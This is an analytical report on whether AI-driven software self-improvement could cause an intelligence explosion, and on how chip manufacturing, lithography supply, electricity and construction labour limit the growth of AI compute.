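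*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. It also proposes testing whether improvements found in small training runs also work in large ones. Only a few companies have enough compute to run the second test at full scale.

### Do discoveries come fast enough?

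Even if AI labour can replace compute, the software loop needs a steady supply of discoveries. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two copies. Suppose the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18. The three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the number of copies keeps growing. If the second and third doublings instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. If this pattern continued forever, efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

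The return to research, r, is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Self-improvement accelerates if r is above one and slows if r is below one, though even then it could be fast for a while. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, AI software would become about 30 times as capable in the first year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly comparable to the present rate of progress from software and hardware together.

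Their main evidence is Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) put r for AI software at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and the threshold falls well inside that range.

The image recognition estimate comes from years in which compute was growing fast. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of about two thirds in research, based on how they think AI companies split research spending between chips and staff. If compute stops growing and only labour grows, r falls to about a third of its measured value. An r of 1.4 becomes less than 0.5, and the software loop dies out even with ρ at zero, where there is no ceiling.

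A survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a rough check on that weight. It asked the company's researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If the two losses would do equal damage, the weight of compute is about 0.59. This is at the bottom of Ho and Whitfill's range of 0.59 to 0.75, which suggests that their estimate was about right or slightly too high.

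Davidson nevertheless considers the returns "comfortably good enough" for an explosion when ρ is zero. Part of the disagreement arises because the estimate of 1.4 covers only training efficiency. Eth and Davidson think improvements made after training might double that figure, and new capabilities might double it again. That would raise r from 1.4 to 5.6, and a third of that is still about 1.9. Nobody has measured either doubling well, so the answer depends on two rough guesses.

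Ho and Whitfill also distrust the underlying data. Researchers often estimate the amount of research by counting papers in one field, but important ideas in language models came from work on images. Counting only the staff and chips of AI companies misses what those companies learn from universities. University research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise the estimated return. For output, researchers have only an average rate of improvement, which hides any recent acceleration.

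### Dividing research among a million AI workers

A company with a million AI researchers also has to find something useful for each of them to do. A factory can double its output by doubling all its inputs, but a research group that repeats the same work discovers nothing new. Trammell argues that the standard growth models overlook this difference (*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, 2026).

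The standard models allow for diminishing returns to extra researchers, but they still imply that progress can go as fast as anyone likes if enough researchers work at the same time. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

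Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning whatever helps people or AI systems divide up research and combine the results. One example is the software Anthropic uses to coordinate teams of agents. The pace of research then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them all at once. If those means improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, the standard conclusions hold. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve more slowly than the technology itself, AI may progress faster than before without continuing to accelerate.

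More chips would only partly solve this problem, because some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier steps to finish. A company with more chips can run more experiments side by side, but it needs faster chips or better methods to shorten each one. Faster chips come from the chip technology loop and better methods from the software loop, so the chip production loop can't shorten experiments on its own.

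The other difficulty is coordination, where AI systems have a clear advantage over people because each new copy starts with all the others' knowledge and can read all their logs. Trammell expects a large one-time gain when AI takes over from human teams. But copies of the same model share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

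Nobody knows how low this limit is. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to work on a problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and seeing when extra agents start to duplicate one another's work. METR's test doesn't measure this, since each model worked independently. Until somebody runs such an experiment, the "1,000 times the labour" column in the table is best read as an upper estimate of what a thousand times as many AI researchers would achieve.

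### If compute grows more slowly

AI companies are still buying chips, so compute growth is more likely to slow than to stop. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate how a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective training compute, that algorithms improve only through experiments, and that improvements get harder to find.

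When ideas keep getting harder to find, a constant number of experiments yields slower and slower progress, so a company has to keep increasing its experimental compute to improve algorithms at a steady rate. Over time, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute, where λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up progress and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

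If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then:

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon when effective training compute rises by 1%. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon and compute each grew at a roughly constant rate. For both to be true in this model, γ has to be constant. The two growth rates are then proportional, so if the growth rate of compute halves, a time horizon that was doubling every seven months will double every 14.

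Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so most of the difference between them comes from compute. The time horizon rose fairly steadily with compute over a roughly 10,000-fold range. They estimated γ at about 0.45, which means that ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. However, the gains were somewhat smaller for the largest models, and the test covered only two families.

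One forecast is based on OpenAI's own projections of its computing budget, under which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. In this forecast, the slowdown delays AI that can do month-long tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Longer tasks and higher reliability are delayed more because a larger share of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins. If the tailing-off among the largest models is real, even AI that can do week-long tasks is delayed by seven years, compared with two in the main forecast.

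Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth still cuts time-horizon growth by about 45%, rather than 50%. That calculation seems to give labour the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill gave to compute, and correcting this would bring the figure closer to 50%.

The forecast's assumptions rule out a software explosion, so it is not evidence against one. It assumes that only experiments improve algorithms, in which case adding a million AI researchers would make no difference. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and present their forecast as valid only until a software explosion begins. The forecast describes what happens if Whitfill and Wu's alternative model is right and large experiments have no substitute.

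Since then, the time horizon has grown faster than the proportional rule would suggest. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from November 2026, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, whereas a doubling time of seven months gives slightly more than threefold. Compute alone could explain the change only if its growth rate had nearly doubled, and METR is confident that such an increase did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic.

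AI research by AI may not be the explanation either, or not all of it. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, posted on LessWrong in early 2026, already found tenfold annual growth in time horizons, up from about threefold before 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* connects a similar acceleration with the reasoning models that appeared in 2024, when AI did little of the research. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The LessWrong post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizeable share of compute and developers could no longer expand it so quickly. By November 2026, METR's figures showed no slowdown.

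METR's measurements have also changed, because most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less and it had to add longer ones (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). Success on its tasks is easy to check, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks like that.

Real research seems to be harder for AI. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task AI can complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. OpenAI's figures show its agents completing 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. A rough curve through those four numbers suggests that the 50% time horizon on real research was a little over two hours in October and was doubling about every five months. That is faster than the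 old trend of seven months, but a much smaller break from it than METR's 3.6 months.

### When software outruns the hardware

AI could also improve faster than anyone can supply the chips to run it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this possibility, starting from a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. Burtsev's number compares how much each improvement in AI speeds up later research with how much harder the next improvement becomes. When it is above one, gains grow from one development cycle to the next. This condition is closely related to Cunningham and colleagues' test, which requires each extra point of capability to make research about 15% more productive.

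In Burtsev's basic model, extra compute speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. A company with a huge budget could therefore progress very fast even if its improvement loop doesn't sustain itself. The length of the development cycle also limits growth. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a gain can grow by at most half every six months, however much research the company does. Improvements can also spread between companies, so the loop may sustain itself across the industry even if it doesn't within any single company.

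Burtsev then accounts for hardware using "physical headroom", which is the compute available when software reaches human-level AI, divided by the compute needed to run AI of that level. For illustration, Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as human-level AI, and that available compute grows by about 28% a year (a continuous rate of 0.25). In the scenario Burtsev uses, software alone would take about 12 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence.

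With a headroom of 8, compute has to grow another 12.5-fold, which takes about 10 years. The hardware is ready before the software, so it doesn't delay superintelligence. With a headroom of 2, compute has to grow 50-fold, which takes nearly 16 years, so superintelligence arrives about four years later than the software alone would allow. With a headroom of 0.75, there isn't enough compute to run even human-level AI when the software is ready, so both human-level AI and superintelligence are delayed.

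All these numbers are invented, and better algorithms could let superintelligence run on much less hardware than Burtsev assumes. The model also assumes that the hardware shortage limits the use of AI without changing the reproduction number. But an AI system that needs more hardware than is available can't do research on its successor, so a shortage would probably weaken the self-improvement loop as well.

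By the same arithmetic, a faster software loop could make the supply chain matter more. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, software goes from human-level AI to superintelligence in less than six months. Compute grows by about 12% in that time, so the headroom would have to be about 90 at the start. If it were smaller, software improvements would run out before AI reached superintelligence, and further progress would have to wait for people to make more chips and build the power supply to run them.

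## What human work goes into AI chips, and how fast can output grow?

AI chip factories need few people on the production line, where machines carry the wafers, print the circuits and measure the results. Many more people design the chips, build the factories, install and repair the equipment, and work out why some chips fail. In late 2026, a shortage of equipment limits output more than a shortage of people to run it, though people have to build the equipment too.

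### From design to finished chip

Making a processor for an AI data centre, such as one of NVIDIA's, involves several steps that only a few firms can carry out. The times below are rough, and some steps overlap.

| Step | Time | Main firms |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Two to three years | NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom and Google, using software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens |
| Blank wafers | Weeks | Five large makers, led by Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan |
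| Lithography | At best 16 seconds per wafer for each layer | ASML, which makes the machines |
| All processing in the fab, including lithography | Three months or more | TSMC, Samsung and Intel |
| Memory | Months, alongside the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Packaging and testing | Weeks | TSMC, ASE and Amkor |

Engineers first decide what the chip should do and describe its circuits in a specialised programming language. Software converts the description into a layout of billions of transistors. The engineers spend much of their time checking the design, because a mistake they find only in the finished chip can delay them by months. They also reuse a lot of earlier work, and TSMC offers a library of about 93,000 ready-made components. Once the design is ready, machines write it onto masks, which act as stencils for the layers of the chip.

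Wafer makers use machines to cut and polish blank wafers, while people tend the machines and check the quality. TSMC's annual report for 2025 describes the supply of wafers, chemicals, gases and lithographic materials as in balance with demand, so none of these was holding back output.

Lithography prints the mask's pattern onto the wafer. For the finest patterns, fabs use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which only ASML's machines can supply. In each machine, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. The droplets turn into plasma and give off the light, and mirrors from the German firm Carl Zeiss direct it to the mask and then to the wafer. Nobody handles the wafer, but ASML's engineers install the machines and help maintain them. The company has more than 44,000 staff and 5,100 suppliers, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025.

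Other machines in the fab add thin films, etch them away, implant atoms and clean the surface. The wafer goes through hundreds of such steps as the layers build up. An automated transport system carries it from machine to machine, and software sets the order in which wafers are processed. Technicians repair the equipment, and engineers adjust the process and trace the causes of defects.

TSMC had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025, including 24,917 technicians and 44,690 "professionals", the group that covers most engineers. Over the year, the number of technicians grew by 2%, the number of professionals by 10% and revenue by 32%. Higher prices probably account for some of the extra revenue, but it seems clear that TSMC can expand a lot without hiring technicians at the same rate. It is adding engineers faster, and much of their work is analysis that AI could take over. However, equipment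 engineers also do hands-on work on the machines.

An AI processor also needs very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Memory makers produce the chips in their own fabs, stack them, and connect the layers through tiny vertical holes. Packaging machines then place the processor and several HBM stacks side by side on a thin base full of wiring. TSMC does much of this packaging itself and has developed a new wafer carrier to extend automated transport to its packaging lines. Finally, test equipment checks each part, and engineers investigate the failures.

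### Workers, equipment and waiting

Hiring more workers won't always let chipmakers meet demand, because they may instead need more equipment or have to wait for a process to finish.

Chipmakers do run short of workers. According to TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total*, citing the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, TSMC has already sent almost all the teams it can spare in Taiwan to new sites. The fabs under construction are in Taiwan, the United States, Germany and Japan, so the same experienced people are needed in four countries at once.

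The shortage of lithography equipment is easier to measure. The table shows ASML's output of low-NA EUV machines, its main type. It leaves out the newer high-NA machines, which print finer patterns and cost about $400 million each. ASML counted only four of those in its 2025 sales.

| Year | Low-NA EUV machines | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 42 | Sales |
| 2025 | 44 | Sales |
| 2026 | About 65 | Capacity |
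| 2027 | About 85 | Planned capacity |
| 2028 | About 110 | Capacity if ASML goes ahead with a further 30% increase |

The sales figures come from ASML's *Financial performance*, and the later ones from the plans ASML (2026) announced in July. By October, ASML had concluded that even these increases would not meet demand in 2027 or 2028 (CNA, *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply*, 2026). Customers already wait more than a year between order and delivery (Jacob, *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*, 2026).

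The investment bank TD Cowen estimates that TSMC could get 38 EUV machines in 2027 but would like about 45 (quoted in Lapedus, 2026, *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*). This shortfall of about one in six would slow the growth of TSMC's output but not cut its output by a sixth, because the new machines add to those it already has.

ASML's planned output increases for 2027 and 2028 need no extra clean rooms, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the company's July call with investors. One way to raise output in the same space is to finish each machine sooner. For example, if the clean rooms hold 40 machines at once, cutting the time each takes from eight months to six raises output from 60 machines a year to 80. Jacob reports that ASML is trying to shorten this time, but it will not complete the first phase of a new campus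 until 2029.

Only Carl Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines, so ASML can't build machines faster than Zeiss can supply mirrors. According to the blog longform.social, ASML had €1.9 billion in loans to Zeiss at the end of 2025, partly to help pay for Zeiss's expansion. If that is right, ASML either doubts that Zeiss would expand fast enough on its own or wants more control over the expansion. Zeiss still has to build workshops and train people to make some of the most precise mirrors in the world.

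Hiring more people does least to shorten waiting times. A second technician doesn't make a chemical reaction on a wafer finish sooner. Concrete needs about four weeks to approach full strength, and newly installed equipment needs weeks or months of calibration and testing. Other delays come from rules and working patterns that people could change. An executive at Exyte, a German company that builds fabs, has said that construction takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. The executive attributed the difference, about half of the American construction time, to slower permits in the United States and crews working around the clock in Taiwan.

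### What happened in Arizona

TSMC's plant in Phoenix is the best-known test of whether a chipmaker can move advanced production away from the people who know how to do it. The company announced the plant in 2020, began building in 2021 and aimed to start production in 2024. In July 2023, Mark Liu, then its chairman, told investors that production would slip to 2025 because too few workers had the skills to install equipment in a fab. TSMC was sending experienced technicians from Taiwan to help and to train local workers.

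Arizona's building unions rejected that explanation and accused TSMC of using a supposed skills shortage as an excuse to bring in cheaper workers. One union campaigned against the visas. Each side's position on the shortage clearly served its own interests. TSMC and the unions reached an agreement in December 2023 that covered staffing, training and safety.

TSMC also relied on Taiwanese staff to get the fab running. *The New York Times* reported in August 2024 that about half of the plant's 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan. TSMC had also sent hundreds of American engineers to Taiwan, many of them for a year or more, to learn in operating fabs.

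TSMC went to this expense because much of what a fab's staff know is tacit. An experienced engineer may recognise that a machine is drifting before any alarm goes off, and may struggle to explain how. TSMC tries hard to write such knowledge down. Between 2013 and 2025 its staff registered 656,387 trade secrets, or about 50,000 a year. Because these have all been written down, they show how much detail there is to know but not how much remains tacit. TSMC's approach to training is a better clue. It aims for 70% of learning to come from experience, 20% from feedback and guidance, and only 10% from courses. Many companies use the same rule of thumb, so the split doesn't measure how much knowledge is tacit either, but it fits what TSMC did in Arizona.

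The transfer worked sooner than Liu had feared. The first fab entered volume production in the last quarter of 2024, the year TSMC had first promised. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that the share of usable chips in early trials was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the fab was contributing to profits by July 2026. According to Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026), Apple expects more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026, and AMD has shipped millions of server processors made there.

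The second fab suggests that much of the difficulty was a one-time problem. At the first, about two years passed between the arrival of the first chipmaking equipment, in December 2022, and volume production. At the second, TSMC began installing equipment in the autumn of 2026 and plans to start volume production less than a year later, in the third quarter of 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC Arizona expansion on Friday*. That date is only a target, and the second fab benefits from suppliers and services that the first lacked. Still, much of the gap is probably due to having people on site who have done the work before.

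Chen expects equipment to start arriving at TSMC's third Arizona fab in September 2027, and the company has begun to prepare the site of the fourth. President Trump attended the groundbreaking for a fifth phase on December 4, 2026. TSMC employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). The White House estimates that the expansion supports more than 12,000 construction jobs, over three times as many. Around 100,000 people move to Arizona each year, according to local estimates cited in *TSMC expansion strengthens Arizona's talent pull as advanced manufacturing shifts west* (Lee, 2026). Few of them will know how to install a lithography machine, but TSMC has shown that it can train people without that experience.

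TSMC's experience in Arizona therefore supports a moderate view of how hard tacit knowledge is to transfer. The company had to move hundreds of people across the Pacific in both directions, but the transfer took years rather than decades, and the new plant seems to work about as well as the old ones. An AI system trying to run a fab would also have to learn things that nobody has written down. It could learn some of them from sensor data, though, and every copy of the system would then have that knowledge.

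### What AI already does

Engineers were using AI in chip design before language models became useful to them. In 2020, Google researchers described a system, later named AlphaChip, that arranges the large blocks of a chip. This arrangement strongly affects the chip's speed and power use. The system learned by trial and error, and the researchers reported that it could produce a layout in hours, while human engineers took weeks or months. Google has used it for several generations of its own AI chips, though other specialists disputed for years whether it beat good commercial software. Even by Google's account, AlphaChip automated one stage of the design, and engineers still did most of the rest.

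Newer tools cover more of the job. Since 2025, Synopsys and Cadence have been adding AI agents to their design software. These agents can write circuit descriptions, generate tests and correct errors. TSMC has also built machine learning into the design procedures it recommends to customers, to speed up design and checking. This work is close to ordinary programming, where AI agents are already strong, but errors cost more and take longer to fix because a chip company may have to make new masks and wait months for new wafers.

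TSMC uses AI in its fabs to look for defects, predict equipment failures and schedule wafers. It also uses "virtual metrology", which estimates the result of a process step from the machine's sensor readings, so engineers need to measure fewer wafers. More recently, it has introduced generative AI to help engineers detect and analyse process variations. ASML uses AI to improve the order of the steps in building its machines and to diagnose faults at customers' sites, which makes preventive maintenance more efficient. It also uses models inside its products, because they work to the nanometre and a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter.

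Both companies are describing their own tools and have reasons to sound up to date, but they agree on where AI helps. It shortens the time spent thinking between physical steps and gets more out of equipment already installed.

### Would much better AI make many more chips?

There is a good argument that chip production would hardly speed up at first if AI could do every desk job in the industry at ten times human speed but had no robots.

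Fabs raise their yield, the share of chips that work, by repeatedly running wafers, studying the defects and adjusting the process. If a wafer takes 12 weeks to go through the fab and engineers take two weeks to study it, each round lasts 14 weeks. Instant analysis would cut that to 12 weeks, so the fab would learn only about 17% faster. Simulation can't yet replace the wafers, because hundreds of steps affect one another in ways nobody fully understands. A change to an early step may cause a defect that appears only much later.

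New capacity runs into similar limits. AI could plan a fab in days, but construction workers would still have to build it and ASML would still have to deliver the machines. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) argues more broadly that nobody can rapidly increase production of one advanced product without also increasing production of all its components, and that whatever people have to do by hand is slow. The essay was about giant computing clusters and robot factories, but its argument applies equally to a company with 5,100 suppliers.

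One weakness of the yield example is that it assumes AI would run the same experiments as people and only study them faster. If better analysis let a fab reach its target in five 12-week rounds instead of ten, it would get there in half the time. Fabs can also run different experiments on different wafers at the same time. The number of rounds AI could save is unknown, but it matters more than how quickly AI can read the results.

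Raising yields can also increase output substantially while a process is new. If AI helps raise the share of working chips from 60% to 90%, the fab produces 50% more good chips with the same equipment. But this gain comes only once, and a fab that already has a 90% yield can't increase its output by more than 11% this way.

Existing lines can also produce better chips. A new design can do more calculations with the same area of silicon, and AI could help engineers find one without waiting for a new fab. Better equipment can raise output too. ASML reports that its NXE:3800E lithography machine handles 230 wafers an hour, 44% more than the previous model's 160. ASML also upgrades machines that customers already own, and CNA reports that the company is relying on such upgrades to ease the shortage until it has more factory space. Output can therefore grow much faster than the number of machines,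 but only if the rest of the line can keep up with faster lithography.

AI could also help to train technicians by answering questions as they work or giving them practice on simulated faults. This would help most at new sites, where there are few experienced colleagues to learn from. But if most of the learning comes from practice, as TSMC assumes, better teaching can shorten only part of the training. It also wouldn't help a fab that has enough technicians but is waiting for a lithography machine.

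The sceptical argument is convincing about the number of wafers but much less so about the amount of compute. AI limited to cognitive work would probably add few wafers in its first two or three years. It might still add a lot of compute by improving designs and yields, at least until hardware improvements became too hard to find. The chip technology loop would therefore speed up well before the chip production loop. Robots could change that, but manufacturers would first have to make them in large numbers.

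### How fast supply is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the world's AI chips rises about 3.3-fold each year. TSMC expects the chip market as a whole, excluding memory, to grow by only about 10% a year through 2030. The two figures aren't directly comparable because TSMC's is in money, but the gap is too large for new factories to explain most of the growth in AI compute.

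Better chips explain part of the growth. If the average new chip were 40% more powerful each year, the number of chips would still have to rise about 2.4-fold a year to give 3.3-fold growth. The industry can't build fabs at that pace. Instead, it has been giving AI a larger share of its existing fabs and converting some old ones. TSMC is converting some of its capacity for an older generation of chips to make advanced ones, according to a TD Cowen analyst quoted by Lapedus.

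The number of AI chips can't keep growing 2.4-fold a year for long. Suppose AI uses a quarter of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity and that capacity grows by 30% a year. At that rate, AI will need all of it in a little over two years. After that, with chip performance improving 1.4-fold a year, compute can grow only about 1.8-fold a year (1.3 × 1.4). The starting share and the growth in capacity are invented, and better yields would postpone the slowdown. But growth will still slow unless the industry adds capacity several times faster than it does now or chips improve much faster.

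Memory has already reached this stage. The research company IDC estimates that supply agreements and advance orders for AI take up about half of the available memory capacity, as Android Authority reported in December 2026 in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*. IDC expects smartphone prices to rise by about 29% in 2026 and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14%. AI companies are in effect outbidding phone buyers. HBM makes the shortage worse because, according to Micron, it needs about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory to store the same amount of data.

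Memory makers are responding by buying more equipment. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that ASML expects its equipment sales to them to rise by about 75% in 2026. The growth comes from both HBM and ordinary memory, and the newest generations also need more EUV layers, according to StatementDog's transcript. Memory makers are therefore competing with TSMC for the same lithography machines, so relieving one shortage may prolong the other. Chipmakers have told ASML that they expect demand for their products to exceed supply until at least 2028.

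Nobody has measured how much labour contributes to each limit, but the evidence supports a rough ranking. Labour matters most in building and equipping fabs, where skills, shift patterns and the number of crews can change the finishing date by a year or more. It matters less directly for EUV machines, because ASML and Zeiss depend on specialists who take years to train but also need floor space, precision equipment and parts from thousands of other firms. Labour contributes little to the memory shortage, which comes mostly from a sudden rise in demand and from factories that companies did not start building two or three years earlier. It has the least effect on the months that a wafer spends in the fab.

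Money is not the main obstacle either. Lapedus reports that analysts expect TSMC's capital spending to rise from $56–60 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in 2028. But neither money nor hiring can make up for a late start. An extra 100,000 trained technicians arriving at the world's fabs in December 2026 would have added few AI chips to 2027 output, though they might have added many if they had started work in 2023 at Zeiss, at ASML and on fab construction sites.

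## What human work goes into powering and building data centres?

An AI chip can't run without electricity, cooling and a building. In the United States, where most of the evidence comes from, getting electricity often takes longer than putting up the building. Construction workers are also scarce, but AI companies can usually hire them away from other projects.

A transformer at the power station raises the electricity's voltage because high-voltage lines lose less energy. Transmission lines carry the power to a substation near the data centre, and more transformers lower the voltage in stages. Switchgear, which consists of heavy-duty switches and circuit breakers, divides the supply between parts of the site and cuts off faulty circuits. The servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the cooling system has to remove.

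| Part | Who builds or installs it | Who keeps it working |
|---|---|---|
| Power station | Turbine makers, pipefitters, mechanics, electricians | Plant operators, mechanics |
| Transmission lines | Surveyors, equipment operators, line workers | Line crews |
| Transformers | Factory workers who wind the coils, crane crews, electricians | Substation technicians |
| Switchgear | Factory assemblers, electricians | Electricians |
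| Cooling | Pipefitters, plumbers, air-conditioning technicians | Air-conditioning technicians |
| Building | Equipment operators, concrete workers, ironworkers, carpenters | A small maintenance crew |

Electricians do much of this work. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, their main American union, estimates that electrical work makes up 45–70% of a data centre's construction budget, according to TechSpot. The union has an interest in a high figure, and the estimate may include equipment as well as wages. It must exclude the chips, though. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of a gigawatt (GW) of server power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, at $44 billion, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware. The rest covers everything else, including land, cooling and construction labour, so the union's estimate implies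 $6–10 billion of electrical work per gigawatt.

### The queue for power

Many developers want gas turbines, which can run around the clock next to the data centre. Three companies dominate the market, and all have more orders than they can fill. Siemens Energy takes three years or more to deliver (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). GE Vernova was taking reservations for 2031 in July (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*), and by December it was selling places for 2032 (MarketBeat, *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*). An executive at the third company, Mitsubishi, told S&P Global that delivery times across the industry had reached five years.

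Outside estimates of the wait for a gas turbine are at least as long. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie puts the average US wait at six years, according to Reuters' *AI power rush sends data centres hunting for used turbines*. The US Department of Energy's *DOE Seeks Input on Gas Turbine Manufacturing to Increase Domestic Energy Production* puts the wait at up to seven years, compared with two to three before demand jumped.

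Customers spend most of this time waiting in a queue. Siemens Energy shipped 6 GW of turbines between April and June 2026. At that rate, its backlog of 69 GW would take almost three years to clear, which matches the wait the company quotes. GE Vernova (2026) had 116 GW under contract in July. It plans to raise output from 20 GW a year in 2026 to 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If output rises steadily between those dates, the company will finish the 116 GW in early 2031.

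AI companies might be able to move ahead of other customers in the queue for turbines, as they have done with memory chips. The investment bank Jefferies, quoted by Reuters, estimates that American data centres account for nearly 17 GW of turbine demand in 2026 and could account for more than three times as much by 2028. Factories should be able to make about 87 GW that year, against total demand of 129 GW. That output would be enough for every American data centre, but only if many other buyers waited or sold their places.

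Turbine makers could also expand faster, but Electrical Contractor's *Meeting the Moment* points out that they risk having too much capacity if the data centre boom fades. They also need skilled workers, and a workshop at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in spring 2026 listed shortages in precision casting, coatings and repair engineering as a long-term problem, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. New machines in GE Vernova's factories usually take 6 to 12 months after installation to reach their planned output.

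The evidence on transformers is thinner. The trade site Clean Power Press reports a wait of 24 to 36 months for the large units that connect power stations to the grid. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, similarly wrote in the company's October 2025 submission to the White House science office that critical electrical equipment often takes more than two years to arrive. Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer capacity by 50%, but not until 2030.

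The grid can take even longer. According to Neon Vagabond's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, a typical American solar, wind or battery project takes about five years to develop and connect, including permits and studies, and a transmission line takes about ten years to build. One line in the Midwest took 13. The utility AEP Ohio stopped connecting new data centres for a time because it couldn't keep up.

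American rules and industry cause much of these delays. According to Lehane, China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51 GW. Much of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their rated capacity, and OpenAI was using the comparison to argue for looser regulation. Still, the gap is wide enough to show that a large country can add power much faster than the United States does.

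### Who loses workers to data centres?

The Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026) provides the broadest evidence on construction labour. In July and August, 1,830 people from American construction firms answered at least part of the survey, and 28% said their firm had worked on a data centre in the past year. Firms reported that data centres had increased competition for skilled workers (58% of firms), pushed up wages (49%) and made jobs harder to fill (36%).

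It is unclear which firms these percentages describe. The association calls them firms "reporting on those effects" in one place and contractors that do data centre work in another. If the second description is right, the 58% amounts to only about 16% of all firms surveyed. Scripps News reported the figure as 58% of construction firms in general.

The association campaigns for training money and work visas, so it has a reason to emphasise shortages. However, its survey also found weak demand in other parts of the industry. In the year before the survey, 37% of firms cut their workforce by at least 5%, slightly more than expanded it by that much. In the six months before the survey, 55% saw a project other than a data centre cancelled, postponed or scaled back. Some of the workers who build data centres may therefore come from projects that had stalled anyway.

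Other workers take data centre jobs for the pay. Skillit, an online hiring platform for construction workers, told Scripps News that these jobs pay about 32% more than other construction work, or roughly $40 an hour instead of $30. This figure comes from one company's data and may partly reflect more experienced workers or harder work. But Oxford Economics also found that building costs in the main data centre markets were rising about twice as fast as the national average in the year to May 2026.

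Local contractors and home builders in Abilene, a city in west Texas, have trouble competing with data centres for electricians. OpenAI's Stargate campus there covers 4 million square feet. One local electrical contractor can pay about $20 an hour, while data centre jobs offer $35 plus overtime and living expenses, according to TechSpot's summary of reporting by *The Texas Tribune*. Builders say that homes take up to two months longer to finish because electricians have left for data centres.

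The Abilene campus kept growing while houses were delayed. Epoch AI estimates that its computing power rose from the equivalent of 130,000 NVIDIA H100 chips in September 2025 to 510,000 in May 2026. The housing delays are therefore evidence that electricians are scarce in Abilene, but not that the shortage has held back AI.

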